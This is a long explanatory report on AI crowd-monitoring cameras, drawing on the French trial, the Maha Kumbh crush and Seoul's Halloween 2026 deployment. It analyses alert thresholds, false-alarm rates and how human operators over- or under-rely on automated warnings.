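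La Quadrature du Net objects that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. For crowd safety alone, longer use has an advantage. Most events in the 2024 trial lasted two or three days, which left little time to correct a bad threshold, and the evaluation committee found that users got more out of the software as they gained experience. A station that ran it for three months could also check a sample of the video for missed events. But in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the committee would continue its work. If nobody collects better figures than in 2024, the main question could be unanswered when the authorisation ends in 2030.

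### The Maha Kumbh crush

France had no fatal crush during its trial, but there was one in India at the Maha Kumbh, a festival with AI cameras. In the early hours of 29 January 2025, one of the main bathing days, the crush killed pilgrims near the meeting point of the Ganges and the Yamuna in Prayagraj. Before the festival, the state of Uttar Pradesh had promoted its network of about 2,700 cameras. More than 300 of them used AI, which was supposed to estimate crowd density and alert a central control room.

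The death toll is disputed. The police first put it at 30, and the state government later raised it to 37. In June 2025 the BBC reported that it had identified at least 82 deaths after visiting families across several states. It also found that crushes had occurred in four places that day, not only at the main bathing site. The locations matter almost as much as the death toll for assessing the cameras, because an evaluation based on the official account would examine the alerts for one riverbank and might leave out other places where people died.

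An official who spoke anonymously claimed that the software had raised its alerts in time but too few police officers were available to act on them. This is plausible, since the police at Itaewon also had warnings but hardly anyone to send. But anyone who had helped to buy or run the cameras would also have a motive to say this. The claim is weak evidence because it is anonymous and includes no times or places.

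An alert "in time" can also mean very little. Tens of millions of people were expected in Prayagraj for that bathing day, and if the threshold was low enough, many of the cameras near the river could have been raising alerts all night. Some alert would then have preceded a crush wherever it happened. The claim would mean much more if the software had flagged the right place while raising few alerts elsewhere.

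According to the police, the main crush happened when a crowd broke through barricades and trampled pilgrims who were sleeping or waiting on the ground by the river. A person lying down takes up roughly a square metre, so the density where the victims lay could have been about one person per square metre until moments before the crowd reached them. At that density, an alert for that spot would not have sounded. A useful alert would have covered the crowd behind the barricades and reported that people were lying in its path.

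The state government appointed a three-member judicial commission, led by a retired High Court judge, and gave it a month to report. It later extended the deadline and added the number of deaths to the commission's task. Investigators would need the control room's log to test the official's claim, showing when each alert arrived, the location and density it reported, who saw it and where the nearest available officers were. They would also need to know how many similar alerts had arrived that night from places where nothing happened.

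With that log, they could distinguish three failures that look the same from outside: the software missed the build-up, it reported the build-up among hundreds of similar alerts, or it gave a clear warning to people who had nobody to send. More cameras might help with the first, would probably make the second worse, and would do nothing about the third.

### Seoul's cameras at Halloween 2026

Seoul designed its system to address the failures of 2022, when repeated calls about the crowd in Itaewon led to almost no response. The city has 1,094 cameras with crowd-sensing software. For Halloween 2026 it concentrated on the 361 in 14 areas where it expected large crowds. It chose the areas using past crowd data, street layout and the likely demand for police and ambulances, according to 김.

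When a camera in Seoul measures 5 to 6 people per square metre, which the city classes as "serious", the alarm goes automatically to the control rooms of the city, the district, the police and the fire service. The control rooms therefore no longer depend on officers in the street to report the danger.

Sending the same alarm to four control rooms also creates a risk that each will assume another is dealing with it. In the eight busiest areas, including Itaewon, the plan addresses this by having the ministry, the city, the district, the police and the fire service share an on-site situation room. They can also all use a common radio channel. Itaewon also had a command bus with video links and powerful loudspeakers, so the people who received an alarm could speak to the crowd.

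In addition to using cameras, the city estimates the number of people in each district from mobile-phone signals. It also sent drones over three areas, including Hongdae and Gangnam, to look for bottlenecks in alleys that staff couldn't see from the ground. Site managers, police and firefighters could watch the drone video live.

As the earlier calculations showed, a threshold of 5 to 6 leaves little time if an alley is filling quickly. Whether the alarm comes too late depends on what staff do before it. In Seoul, besides the road closure and one-way routes, the city had people on the spot to direct pedestrians. If those measures keep most alleys well below the threshold, the alarm is a backup, but it probably comes too late if staff wait for it before they act.

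### Why a quiet night proves little

Seoul had no major accident during Halloween 2026. As with Mumbai's festival, this is only weak evidence that the cameras worked.

Suppose that, without the cameras, there would be a fatal crush on one Halloween in 20. Any given Halloween would then have a 95% chance of being quiet even without them. Someone who starts with equal odds on the cameras preventing every crush and doing nothing should raise the probability that they prevent every crush from 50% to only 51% after one quiet Halloween, and to 63% after ten in a row. The city would have to wait decades for strong evidence of this kind, and it would have replaced the cameras several times by then.

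Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes nothing else has changed. In 2022 there were 137 police officers in the Itaewon district. In 2026 the city planned to have 1,620 safety staff there, about half of the 3,271 it deployed across all 14 areas. The two figures don't count the same kinds of people, but the difference is very large. If the staff, the closed road and the one-way alleys had already reduced the risk to one Halloween in 100, ten quiet years would raise the undecided person's confidence only from 50% to 52.5%.

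Similarly, the Maha Kumbh crush doesn't prove that the AI cameras there were useless, since they may have helped prevent others during the festival, which lasted more than six weeks. One disaster is stronger evidence about whether a system works than one quiet night, because a disaster would be more surprising if the system worked, but it doesn't show which part failed.

The city can learn much more from the alarms than from the outcome of the night. With 361 cameras running for three nights, there may be dozens of occasions when an alley approached 5 people per square metre. For each one, someone could check the video to see whether the alley was really that crowded, when the alarm arrived and what staff did next. Suppose there were 40 such occasions, the system caught 36 of them, and in 30 the density began to fall within five minutes of staff holding people back. That would be far better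 evidence than another Halloween without deaths, especially if someone also checked similar alleys where nobody intervened. Cities tend to announce how many cameras and staff they used, but those numbers don't measure any of this.

The French evaluation has gaps, but it is useful because it counted alerts and examined what people did with them. It found that the software was usually right about density but almost never gave security teams a reason to move. A city that published the same figures and a sample of the events its cameras missed would let others judge whether its system does better.

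## False alarms, missed events and where to set the threshold

The French density alerts were right about nine times in ten, partly because small groups often stand at more than 5 people per square metre. Crowding that could kill someone is much rarer, so even a very accurate detector for it can raise mostly false alarms.

### Why rare danger makes most alerts false

Suppose software checks 300 cameras once a minute for ten hours, or 180,000 checks. In 18 of them, the crowd in view is dangerous. The software has a recall of 95%, so it raises about 17 correct alerts. Its false-alarm rate, the share of safe checks that set off an alert, is 0.1%, so the almost 180,000 safe checks produce about 180 false alerts. Only 17 of the 197 alerts are correct, a precision of about 9%.

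*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

Here b is the base rate, the share of checks in which there is real danger, which is 0.01% in the example. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 checks.

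Computer-security researchers have the same problem when they try to detect break-ins from unusual network activity, as Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and few got as low as 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the crowd software would raise 1,800 false alerts in ten hours, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

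An organiser can also improve precision by choosing which cameras to monitor. If all 18 dangerous checks came from 30 cameras at known bottlenecks, monitoring only those cameras would cut the false alerts to 18 and raise precision to 49%. But the software would then miss any danger elsewhere, as it did at Gare de Lyon.

### What a 9% chance of danger justifies

Let C be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and L the loss that timely action avoids when there is. If the probability of danger is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is better when

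p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L)

Say L is 99. Looking at a camera has a penalty of 1, so it is worthwhile if the alert's chance of being correct is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Closing a gate has a penalty of 33, because visitors miss part of the event and a queue builds up outside. It is worthwhile if that chance is above 33/(33 + 99), or 25%. An alert with a 9% chance of being correct therefore justifies looking at the camera but not closing the gate.

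No single threshold works for both. If the software raised alerts at 1% and staff closed a gate each time, most closures would be needless. If it waited until 25%, operators would never see many of the situations worth checking. The table adds two more actions, again with invented costs and an L of 99:

| Action | Cost if needless | Worthwhile above | Needless actions accepted per necessary one |
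|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the camera | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Send a steward to look | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| Close a gate | 33 | 25% | 3 |
| Stop the show | 99 | 50% | 1 |

The last column may offer the easiest way to choose thresholds in practice. Many commanders could say how many needless gate closures they would accept to avoid missing a necessary one, but few could assign a numerical value to a death.

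L should include only the loss that the action can still prevent. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a medical paper, gives an example in which the loss is 95 from an undetected disease and 15 from one that is detected and treated. Treatment therefore avoids a loss of 80. If a needless intervention causes a loss of 5, the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. In a crowd, L shrinks as time runs out. If an alert comes so late that closing the gate would avoid a loss of only 33, the threshold for closing it rises from 25% to 50%. If nobody is free to act on what an operator sees, looking at the camera prevents almost no loss.

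*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) studied alarms for business processes, such as one to detect people who keep receiving unemployment benefits after finding a job. In tests on records of real processes, changing the threshold as a case progressed reduced the total cost. The same should be true of crowds, although nobody has comparable records of crowds that became dangerous.

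Weather forecasters often use C/L instead. In *The boy who cried wolf* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), villagers incur C every time they respond, whether or not there is a wolf, and L is the whole loss if they stay at home when there is one. For the gate, L is then 132, so the threshold is 33/132, which is again 25%. Using the earlier L of 99 in this formula would wrongly give 33%.

Roulston and Smith also show that when users dislike false alarms, it can be better to set the threshold above C/L. They argue that a forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning has already made assumptions about the user's costs and tolerance for false alarms. A company that ships crowd software with a fixed alarm threshold makes the same kind of assumptions about customers whose gates and streets are very different.

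The formula takes a probability, but most crowd software reports density. Converting density into probability requires records of what happened after many similar readings. Dangerous crowds are rare, so for now the formula is more useful for ranking actions by how much certainty they need than for setting exact percentages.

### Staged alerts

A system can have several thresholds, each with its own alert. Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave Drishti five levels, from green for normal to red for critical. In their account of the Mauni Amavasya bathing day at the Kumbh Mela, Drishti detected an unusual rise in density at minute 7 and issued a critical alert at minute 11. Density had stabilised by minute 14. If operators saw the first detection, they had four more minutes than a critical alert alone would have given them.

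The paper also puts the warning 11 minutes before the corridor would have become unmanageable. Nobody can check this figure, because the corridor never became unmanageable. The fatal crush of January 2025 also happened on Mauni Amavasya, so if the account is about that year, it leaves out the crush.

Staging alerts doesn't have to cause delay, provided the software can go straight to the highest level when density jumps. The main drawback is the extra low-level alerts, which take up operators' time. An alert can also turn on and off repeatedly when density hovers around a threshold. Engineers call this chattering and reduce it with a deadband. For example, an alert might start at 5 people per square metre but end only when density falls below 4.5. The alert then continues for a little while after density drops below 5.

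### Waiting for a second reading

Many false alarms are brief, so a short delay before alerting removes them. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care unit where a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%.

In the example with 300 cameras, the software could require two dangerous readings in a row, a minute apart. If errors were independent, both readings would be wrong in only one safe pair in a million, and false alerts would almost disappear. But errors can repeat, because a wet lens is usually still wet a minute later. If half the false readings repeat, about 90 of the 180 false alerts remain. Waiting the extra minute also lets density rise by another 0.6 people per square metre in the earlier example of a filling space.

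Some real events won't meet the rule because they end too soon or the software misses one of the readings. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed events by simulating an alarm for changes in a network. At one fairly strict setting, the alarm went off in 90% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive readings cut that to 10%, but the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

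The wait before an alarm should therefore match how long the disturbance lasts. A few seconds are enough to filter out someone walking past the lens, but no acceptable delay would filter out rain, which can last all evening.

### Grouping alerts from one event

Grouping alarms that occur close together reduces the number of messages without making the software more accurate. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) tested phone software that monitors audio for signs of distress. The software raised 304 false alarms in 57 hours of recordings from one volunteer. Grouping them with a 30-minute timeout reduced the number to 20.

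For a crowd, 30 minutes without another alert after the first could be disastrous, because a space can fill in a few minutes. The French evaluation, hosted on the government website Vie publique, warns that too long an interval between alerts can hide events. RATP shortened its interval to 30 seconds for this reason.

A better method is to combine repeated alerts into one entry on the screen, but sound a new alert if the density reaches a higher level. The entry could also show how many reports have come from the same few streets. This might have helped at Itaewon, where staff treated 11 calls as separate requests. But if the software groups alerts over too wide an area, a second crush nearby may look like part of the first.

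### Asking a second sensor

A second sensor can remove false alarms that last too long for a delay to filter out. The same review of clinical alarms describes an algorithm that checked heart-rhythm alarms against blood pressure and cut them by 47% on average across 447 patient records.

Suppose the crowd software raises an alert only if a lidar sensor also detects the event, and the lidar has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, false alerts fall from 180 to about 2, and precision rises from 9% to about 90%. But recall falls from 95% to 86%, because the system now also misses events that the lidar fails to detect.

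Heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar. If the lidar repeats half of the camera's false readings, about 90 false alerts remain and precision is about 15%. Two cameras on the same pole, running the same program, would probably share more errors. Waiting for mobile-phone data could also add a delay of up to five minutes.

Alternatively, the software could raise an alert when either sensor detects danger. Recall would then be 99.5%, but there would be almost 2,000 false alerts. If there is time, it makes sense to check that both sensors agree before taking a disruptive measure such as closing a gate. One sensor should be enough to prompt a quick look at a camera, as long as operators can keep up with the alerts.

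### How many alerts one operator can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with too many alarms for decades. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and routinely ignored them.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes the usual targets for the process industries:

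| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes, normal operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood, with more than 10 alarms in ten minutes | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

The 197 alerts in the example average 3.3 every ten minutes. That rate is poor for one operator and higher than the gas plant's daily average, but if three operators share the alerts, each receives close to the target rate. At the Cannes film festival, the single officer on duty received about 21 alarms every ten minutes, so an average shift was a continuous alarm flood.

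These limits have some experimental support. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, tested people on a pipeline simulator and found that performance dropped severely between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes. The participants were students, and their response time was the same at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* The experiment therefore supports the limit for peaks better than it supports the average limit of one alarm every ten minutes.

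That average is based on how long it takes to deal with a plant fault. The IChemE Safety Centre assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover. A crowd operator can dismiss many false alerts after looking at each for a minute. At that speed, the 20 or so alerts an hour in the example would take about 20 minutes, which seems manageable.

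But crowd alerts come in bursts. When a match ends, all the exits fill at once. If ten alerts arrive together and each takes a minute to handle, the operator reaches the last one after nine minutes, longer than the whole six-minute response in the earlier example. Yet ten alarms in ten minutes would still meet the process industry's target. A crowd control room should therefore set its own limit for bursts, based on the longest time an alert can safely wait. The IChemE Safety Centre also says other industries need to recalibrate the targets.

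Other advice transfers more easily. The UK's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before things get worse. An alert that doesn't meet both conditions only adds to the number operators have to work through.

Stanton argues in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that reducing alarms has often disappointed because it deprives operators of information. In his experiment, people detected the important alarms equally well whether these made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, but how fast alarms arrived did affect their performance. This suggests that low precision may be tolerable if alerts arrive slowly. But the experiment didn't test high precision, and repeated false alarms over months may change how operators respond.

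### Why the software goes quiet

Adjusting thresholds can't recover a danger that the software never measured. The French trial and other tests show several ways this can happen:

| Cause | What can happen | How staff could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knocks or turns the camera | The software monitors the wrong ground | Compare fixed landmarks with a saved picture |
| Rain, glare or darkness | Counts become unreliable | Compare some counts by hand in those conditions |
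| Weak or lost video connection | Too few pictures arrive for the software to work | Check the time and frame rate of the video |
| People or structures block the view | The software leaves out those it can't see | Look from another camera or ask a steward |
| No camera or no software licence | Nobody measures the area | Keep a map of the areas the software covers |

Moving a camera can cause both false alarms and missed events. SNCF avoided cameras that operators could turn or zoom, because the marked area might leave the picture or move to the wrong place. An operator who zoomed in on a worrying crowd could stop the software from measuring it.

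Video connections may fail just when a crowd is largest. The Paris police sent some video over the 4G mobile network, which was sometimes too slow for the detection software. Near the Stade de France, where crowds had saturated the network, they used fibre instead.

Poor light can make crowd counts less accurate even when the picture arrives. In the drone tests by AllGhayth and colleagues, simulated low light raised the average counting error from 37 people to 81. Letting the program adjust itself usually reduced the error, but in one of five runs on clean footage the error was about 65 people, much higher than without the adjustment.

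People hide one another more when the camera is lower. RATP's cameras were usually no more than 2.7 metres up. If a camera is 2.6 metres up and a person 1.7 metres tall stands ten metres away, an equally tall person directly behind must be at least 2.2 metres farther back for the camera to see the top 20 centimetres of their body. With the camera at 6 metres, about half a metre is enough. At 6 people per square metre, the average spacing is only about 0.4 metres, so a low camera may see little beyond the nearest rows.

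Coverage also changes over time. During the Olympics, RATP analysed video from at most 300 of its more than 14,000 cameras at once, and changed the selection every two or three days. The Paris police ran the software only from three hours before an event until two hours after it, so crowds that formed outside those hours could not set off an alert.

### When silence is reassuring

The absence of an alert can be good evidence of safety, but only if the software is measuring the place. Suppose a steward's radio message leads an operator to think there is a 20% chance that a passage is dangerous, and the software has raised no alert.

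If the camera works and the software has a recall of 95%, the silence reduces the chance of danger from 20% to about 1%. If someone has knocked the camera out of position and it shows only a wall, the chance is still 20%. If the operator can't tell, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the camera isn't measuring the passage, the chance of danger is about 8%, which is enough to send a steward according to the earlier table.

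The camera may be least reliable when the danger is greatest. Heavy rain, for example, can spoil the picture while driving people into a covered passage. A recall of 95% measured on dry days is then little help in judging whether the passage is safe when no alarm sounds in the rain.

The software should therefore report when it has stopped receiving usable pictures, instead of continuing to show the last density reading or a zero. It should also group these fault messages, because if a storm affects 100 cameras, 100 separate warnings would bury any crowd alert from the cameras that still work.

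## How operators rely on warnings, and when they rely too much

A message that a camera has failed helps only if the operator then checks the area it covered some other way. Whether an alert protects a crowd also depends on how people respond to it. Research on how people use imperfect automation began in aviation and later spread to hospitals and laboratories.

### Four errors that pull against each other

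| Error | Example in a control room |
|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong alert | Staff close a gate because a knocked camera reports a crowd that isn't there |
| Missing danger because no alert came | An operator sees a queue backing up but assumes the software would have noticed |
| Ignoring a correct alert | An operator dismisses an alert without looking, much as police left most of the calls from Itaewon unanswered |
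| Checking for too long | An operator looks at three more cameras while the passage fills |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what software reports and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Complacency is a related problem in which people stop checking because the software has worked well so far.

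Operators rely too much on an alert when they act on it even though other available evidence, such as the picture or a steward's radio message, shows that it is wrong. Acting on a wrong alert isn't always overreliance, because closing a gate can be worthwhile even when the alert is probably wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a useful definition of the goal, that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Simply making operators more sceptical doesn't achieve this, because they would act on fewer wrong alerts but also ignore more correct ones and spend longer checking the rest.

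### What experts do when the software is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the program's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
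|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect in pathology. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI program's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Experts switched from a correct answer to the program's incorrect one in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), and from an incorrect answer to its correct one in 29.

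The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those in which the program was right. The share must be higher among cases where the program could have misled someone, so the 7% is less reassuring than it looks next to the mammography results. But nobody did the second round without AI, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway.

The program made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But when an estimate crossed the 25% line, the change was more often harmful than helpful. Operators' density estimates could likewise improve on average and still end up on the wrong side of an alert threshold.

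### Does time pressure make people rely on software more?

Several experiments have tested this by varying how much time people had. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had online volunteers choose medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked volunteers to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, then showed them a simulated recognition system's answer and let them change their own. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with advice from software, which they could accept or reject. Rosbach's team gave the pathology experts ten seconds for half of the images.

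| Experiment | Time allowed | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 lay people | Timers on screen, or none | When the recommendation came first, people followed wrong ones 59% of the time instead of 41% |
| Hua and colleagues, 129 lay people | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to see the faces | People changed their answers in 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts | 10 seconds, or no limit | Reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.48 to 0.54, but harmful switches stayed at 7% |
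| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | People detected fewer of the software's errors |

The last result comes from a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

Time pressure increased reliance in these experiments, though only modestly among the experts. Part of the increase in the face-matching task was reasonable, because people who saw the faces for only two seconds made more mistakes at first. They therefore disagreed with a mostly correct system more often and had more reason to change their answers.

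The evidence is less clear on whether time pressure raises reliance equally when the software is right and when it is wrong. Hua and colleagues found that people did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under pressure, but the system made only two errors at each time limit. On those trials, people's accuracy fell after they saw the system's answer, by 44% with a two-second limit and 31% with a ten-second limit. That difference is too large to dismiss, though it could be due to chance.

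People in the same experiment seemed to decide whether to switch answers by how sure they felt. Those who had marked their first answer as a guess switched to the system's answer in 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched in 6.7% of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. These shares include trials where the person and system already agreed, so they are only a rough measure of how well people could tell good advice from bad. The faces had also disappeared by then, whereas a crowd operator can usually look at the video again, which should make a wrong alert easier to reject.

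Relying on software more under pressure can be sensible. In the alien puzzles, people with a timer copied more of the software's mistakes but avoided more of their own. People without AI got 66% right without a timer and 51% with one. When people saw a recommendation first, accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%.

Whether operators see an alert before or after making their own judgement may matter as much as how much time they have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were worse at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. In both, people with less time stayed closer to their starting point. A hurried operator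 who starts with an alert may therefore accept it too easily, while one who has just decided that a crowd is fine may be slow to believe an alert about it.

The older evidence from luggage screening is mixed. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Salatino's team cites the experiment as a case where people agreed with many wrong recommendations, while Rosbach's team cites it as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* did not replicate an earlier finding that people with an automated aid do better under time pressure. It also found that a moderately reliable aid did little to help people who were already good at the task.

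High stakes don't necessarily make people more careful with software. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer but tended to accept wrong recommendations more often, although the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. People may also feel slightly less responsible for a decision when software advises them. Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' sense of responsibility averaged 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. It averaged 73 with the longer time limit and 71 with the shorter one. The researchers reported no effect of the advice or the time limit on how often participants attacked.

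No published experiments of this kind seem to have tested crowd control-room operators. The experiments above measured decisions that people made alone, within seconds or about a minute. A crowd operator may have several minutes, a queue of other alerts, stewards to ask and a commander to persuade. A colleague could catch an operator's mistake, but could also assume that the operator had already checked.

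The systems also differ in accuracy. The face-matching system was right 92.3% of the time, but only about 9% of the alerts in the earlier 300-camera example were correct. The behavior of people who learn to trust a system that is nearly always right is weak evidence of how operators would treat those alerts.

### Relying on silence

They are a better guide to how operators would respond when the software gives no alert. In the same example, the software gave no alert in about 179,800 checks, and only one of those checks was dangerous. An operator could work for months without seeing the software miss a danger. By comparison, the mammography experiment used only ten correct suggestions to build trust.

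Omission errors are therefore a serious risk for a crowd operator, but the time-pressure experiments provide little evidence about them because the software gave advice on every case. An experiment closer to crowd monitoring would have people watch many screens for hours, with a dangerous crowd on one of them and no alert.

Operators who have seen many false alarms have reason to respond less to alerts, while those who have seen the software miss events have reason to watch the screens more closely. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested both kinds of error with videos of road scenes. In the first experiment, the warning system's only errors were missed hazards. In the second, it also raised false alarms, and participants ignored its warnings whether it was more or less reliable. This suggests that false alarms reduce people's willingness to respond more than misses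 do, although the study did not compare the two experiments directly.

The same paper cites a simulator study in which false alarms had a benefit. People who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a critical event, because they had not been depending on it. A control room whose operators distrust the software may therefore be safer when the software fails, but less safe the rest of the time.

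### How strong is the "cry wolf" effect?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alarms after many false ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to designers who set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. If the software flags 95% of dangerous events but operators open only half of its alerts, chosen at random, they will see only 48% of those events.

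Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some nurses ignored alarms, and some staff switched them off. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

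But these findings don't separate disbelief from overload. A nurse who has more alarms than time will leave some unanswered even if she believes every one. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* describes the same difficulty in nuclear control rooms, where frequent and false alarms make it harder to pick out the critical ones. Extra staff would help with overload but wouldn't make operators more likely to believe the alarms.

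Experiments that separate the speed at which alarms arrive from the share that matter give weaker support for the idea that false alarms lead people to ignore later ones. In Stanton's experiment, described earlier, the speed affected performance but the share did not. The paper on road hazards cites some driving-simulator studies in which people responded about equally often despite different false-alarm rates, and others in which false alarms reduced responses. Laboratory sessions are short, though, and people may take months to stop believing alarms.

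The French trial suggests that it matters whether operators understand why the system makes mistakes. One SNCF operator told the Comité d'évaluation that the number of false alerts wasn't bothersome, partly because the reason for them was always clear. Like the officers in Cannes, some Paris police staff were discouraged at first, but they became more positive as the trial went on. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the staff answered alerts faster or more often afterwards.

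### Should the software mark what caused an alert?

During the French trial, neither company's software showed operators what had set off an alert. It gave the type of event, and the operator had to search the picture, and sometimes other cameras, for the cause. The software could mark the cause on the image during setup, but not during events.

RATP would have liked this marking on operators' screens. SNCF didn't want it, preferring that its staff analyse the image themselves without being influenced. The Cannes police also stressed that officers should watch actively, so that a person remained in control.

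Evidence from a laboratory search task with head-mounted displays supports SNCF's concern. Cues showing a target's location helped more than a picture of the target, but people also followed the most effective cue more blindly when it was wrong. In a crowd, a box around one group could draw attention away from a worse crush at the edge of the image.

Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with explanations, but mostly when the prediction was wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, so in a control room they could cause two of the four errors at once.

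Some evidence also supports RATP's view. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft used another task with uncrewed vehicles. People used the software's advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning behind it, but information about the software's confidence didn't help. The researchers caution that showing the reasoning can also make people more inclined to agree with the advice.

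The difference may be whether the explanation gives people something to check. If the software outlines the 6 square metres next to a gate, an operator can see within seconds whether the area is packed or the program has counted a row of umbrellas as heads. An operator can't check a fluent paragraph about rising risk in the same way.

SNCF's approach still influenced its staff, because an alert labelled "density" told them which camera to look at and what to look for. Marking the cause would add some influence, but it would also save them from searching the image for it. RATP's approach is probably better for density alerts, especially if the operator briefly sees the whole picture before the outline appears. This is a guess, because the French trial didn't compare the two displays.

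Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people who could choose how much of the software's reasoning they saw were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

### Recording a human judgement first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure who did this followed 44% of wrong recommendations, down from 59%. They also took longer, 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and accuracy was about the same, at 76% and 74%. Presumably they also rejected more good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues note that such designs can make people less likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct, and that users find the designs less useful.

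Their own experiment shows that advice can come too late. They gave 35 doctors and other clinicians 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children, with limited time to decide on blood transfusions and brain surgery. The AI's recommendation appeared only after the case description ended, and by then the clinicians had already moved on in about a third of the decisions.

When they did see a correct recommendation, they corrected 15 wrong answers but kept 51. Wrong recommendations led them to abandon a correct answer only twice. Late advice did little harm, but it corrected less than a quarter of the mistakes it could have.

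Overall, clinicians' odds of a correct decision were still 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI. The recommendations probably explain only part of this improvement, because clinicians were also more accurate when they chose their final answer before a recommendation could appear (64% correct, compared with 56% in cases without AI).

A crowd operator can't judge a picture entirely unprompted, because the alert is usually the reason for looking. But the software could hide the density figure until the operator has pressed a button for "dangerous", "not dangerous" or "can't tell". If this took 14 seconds longer, as it did in the puzzles, density in the earlier example of a filling space would rise by only 0.14 people per square metre in that time. But if ten alerts were waiting, the operator would finish the last one two minutes and 20 seconds later.

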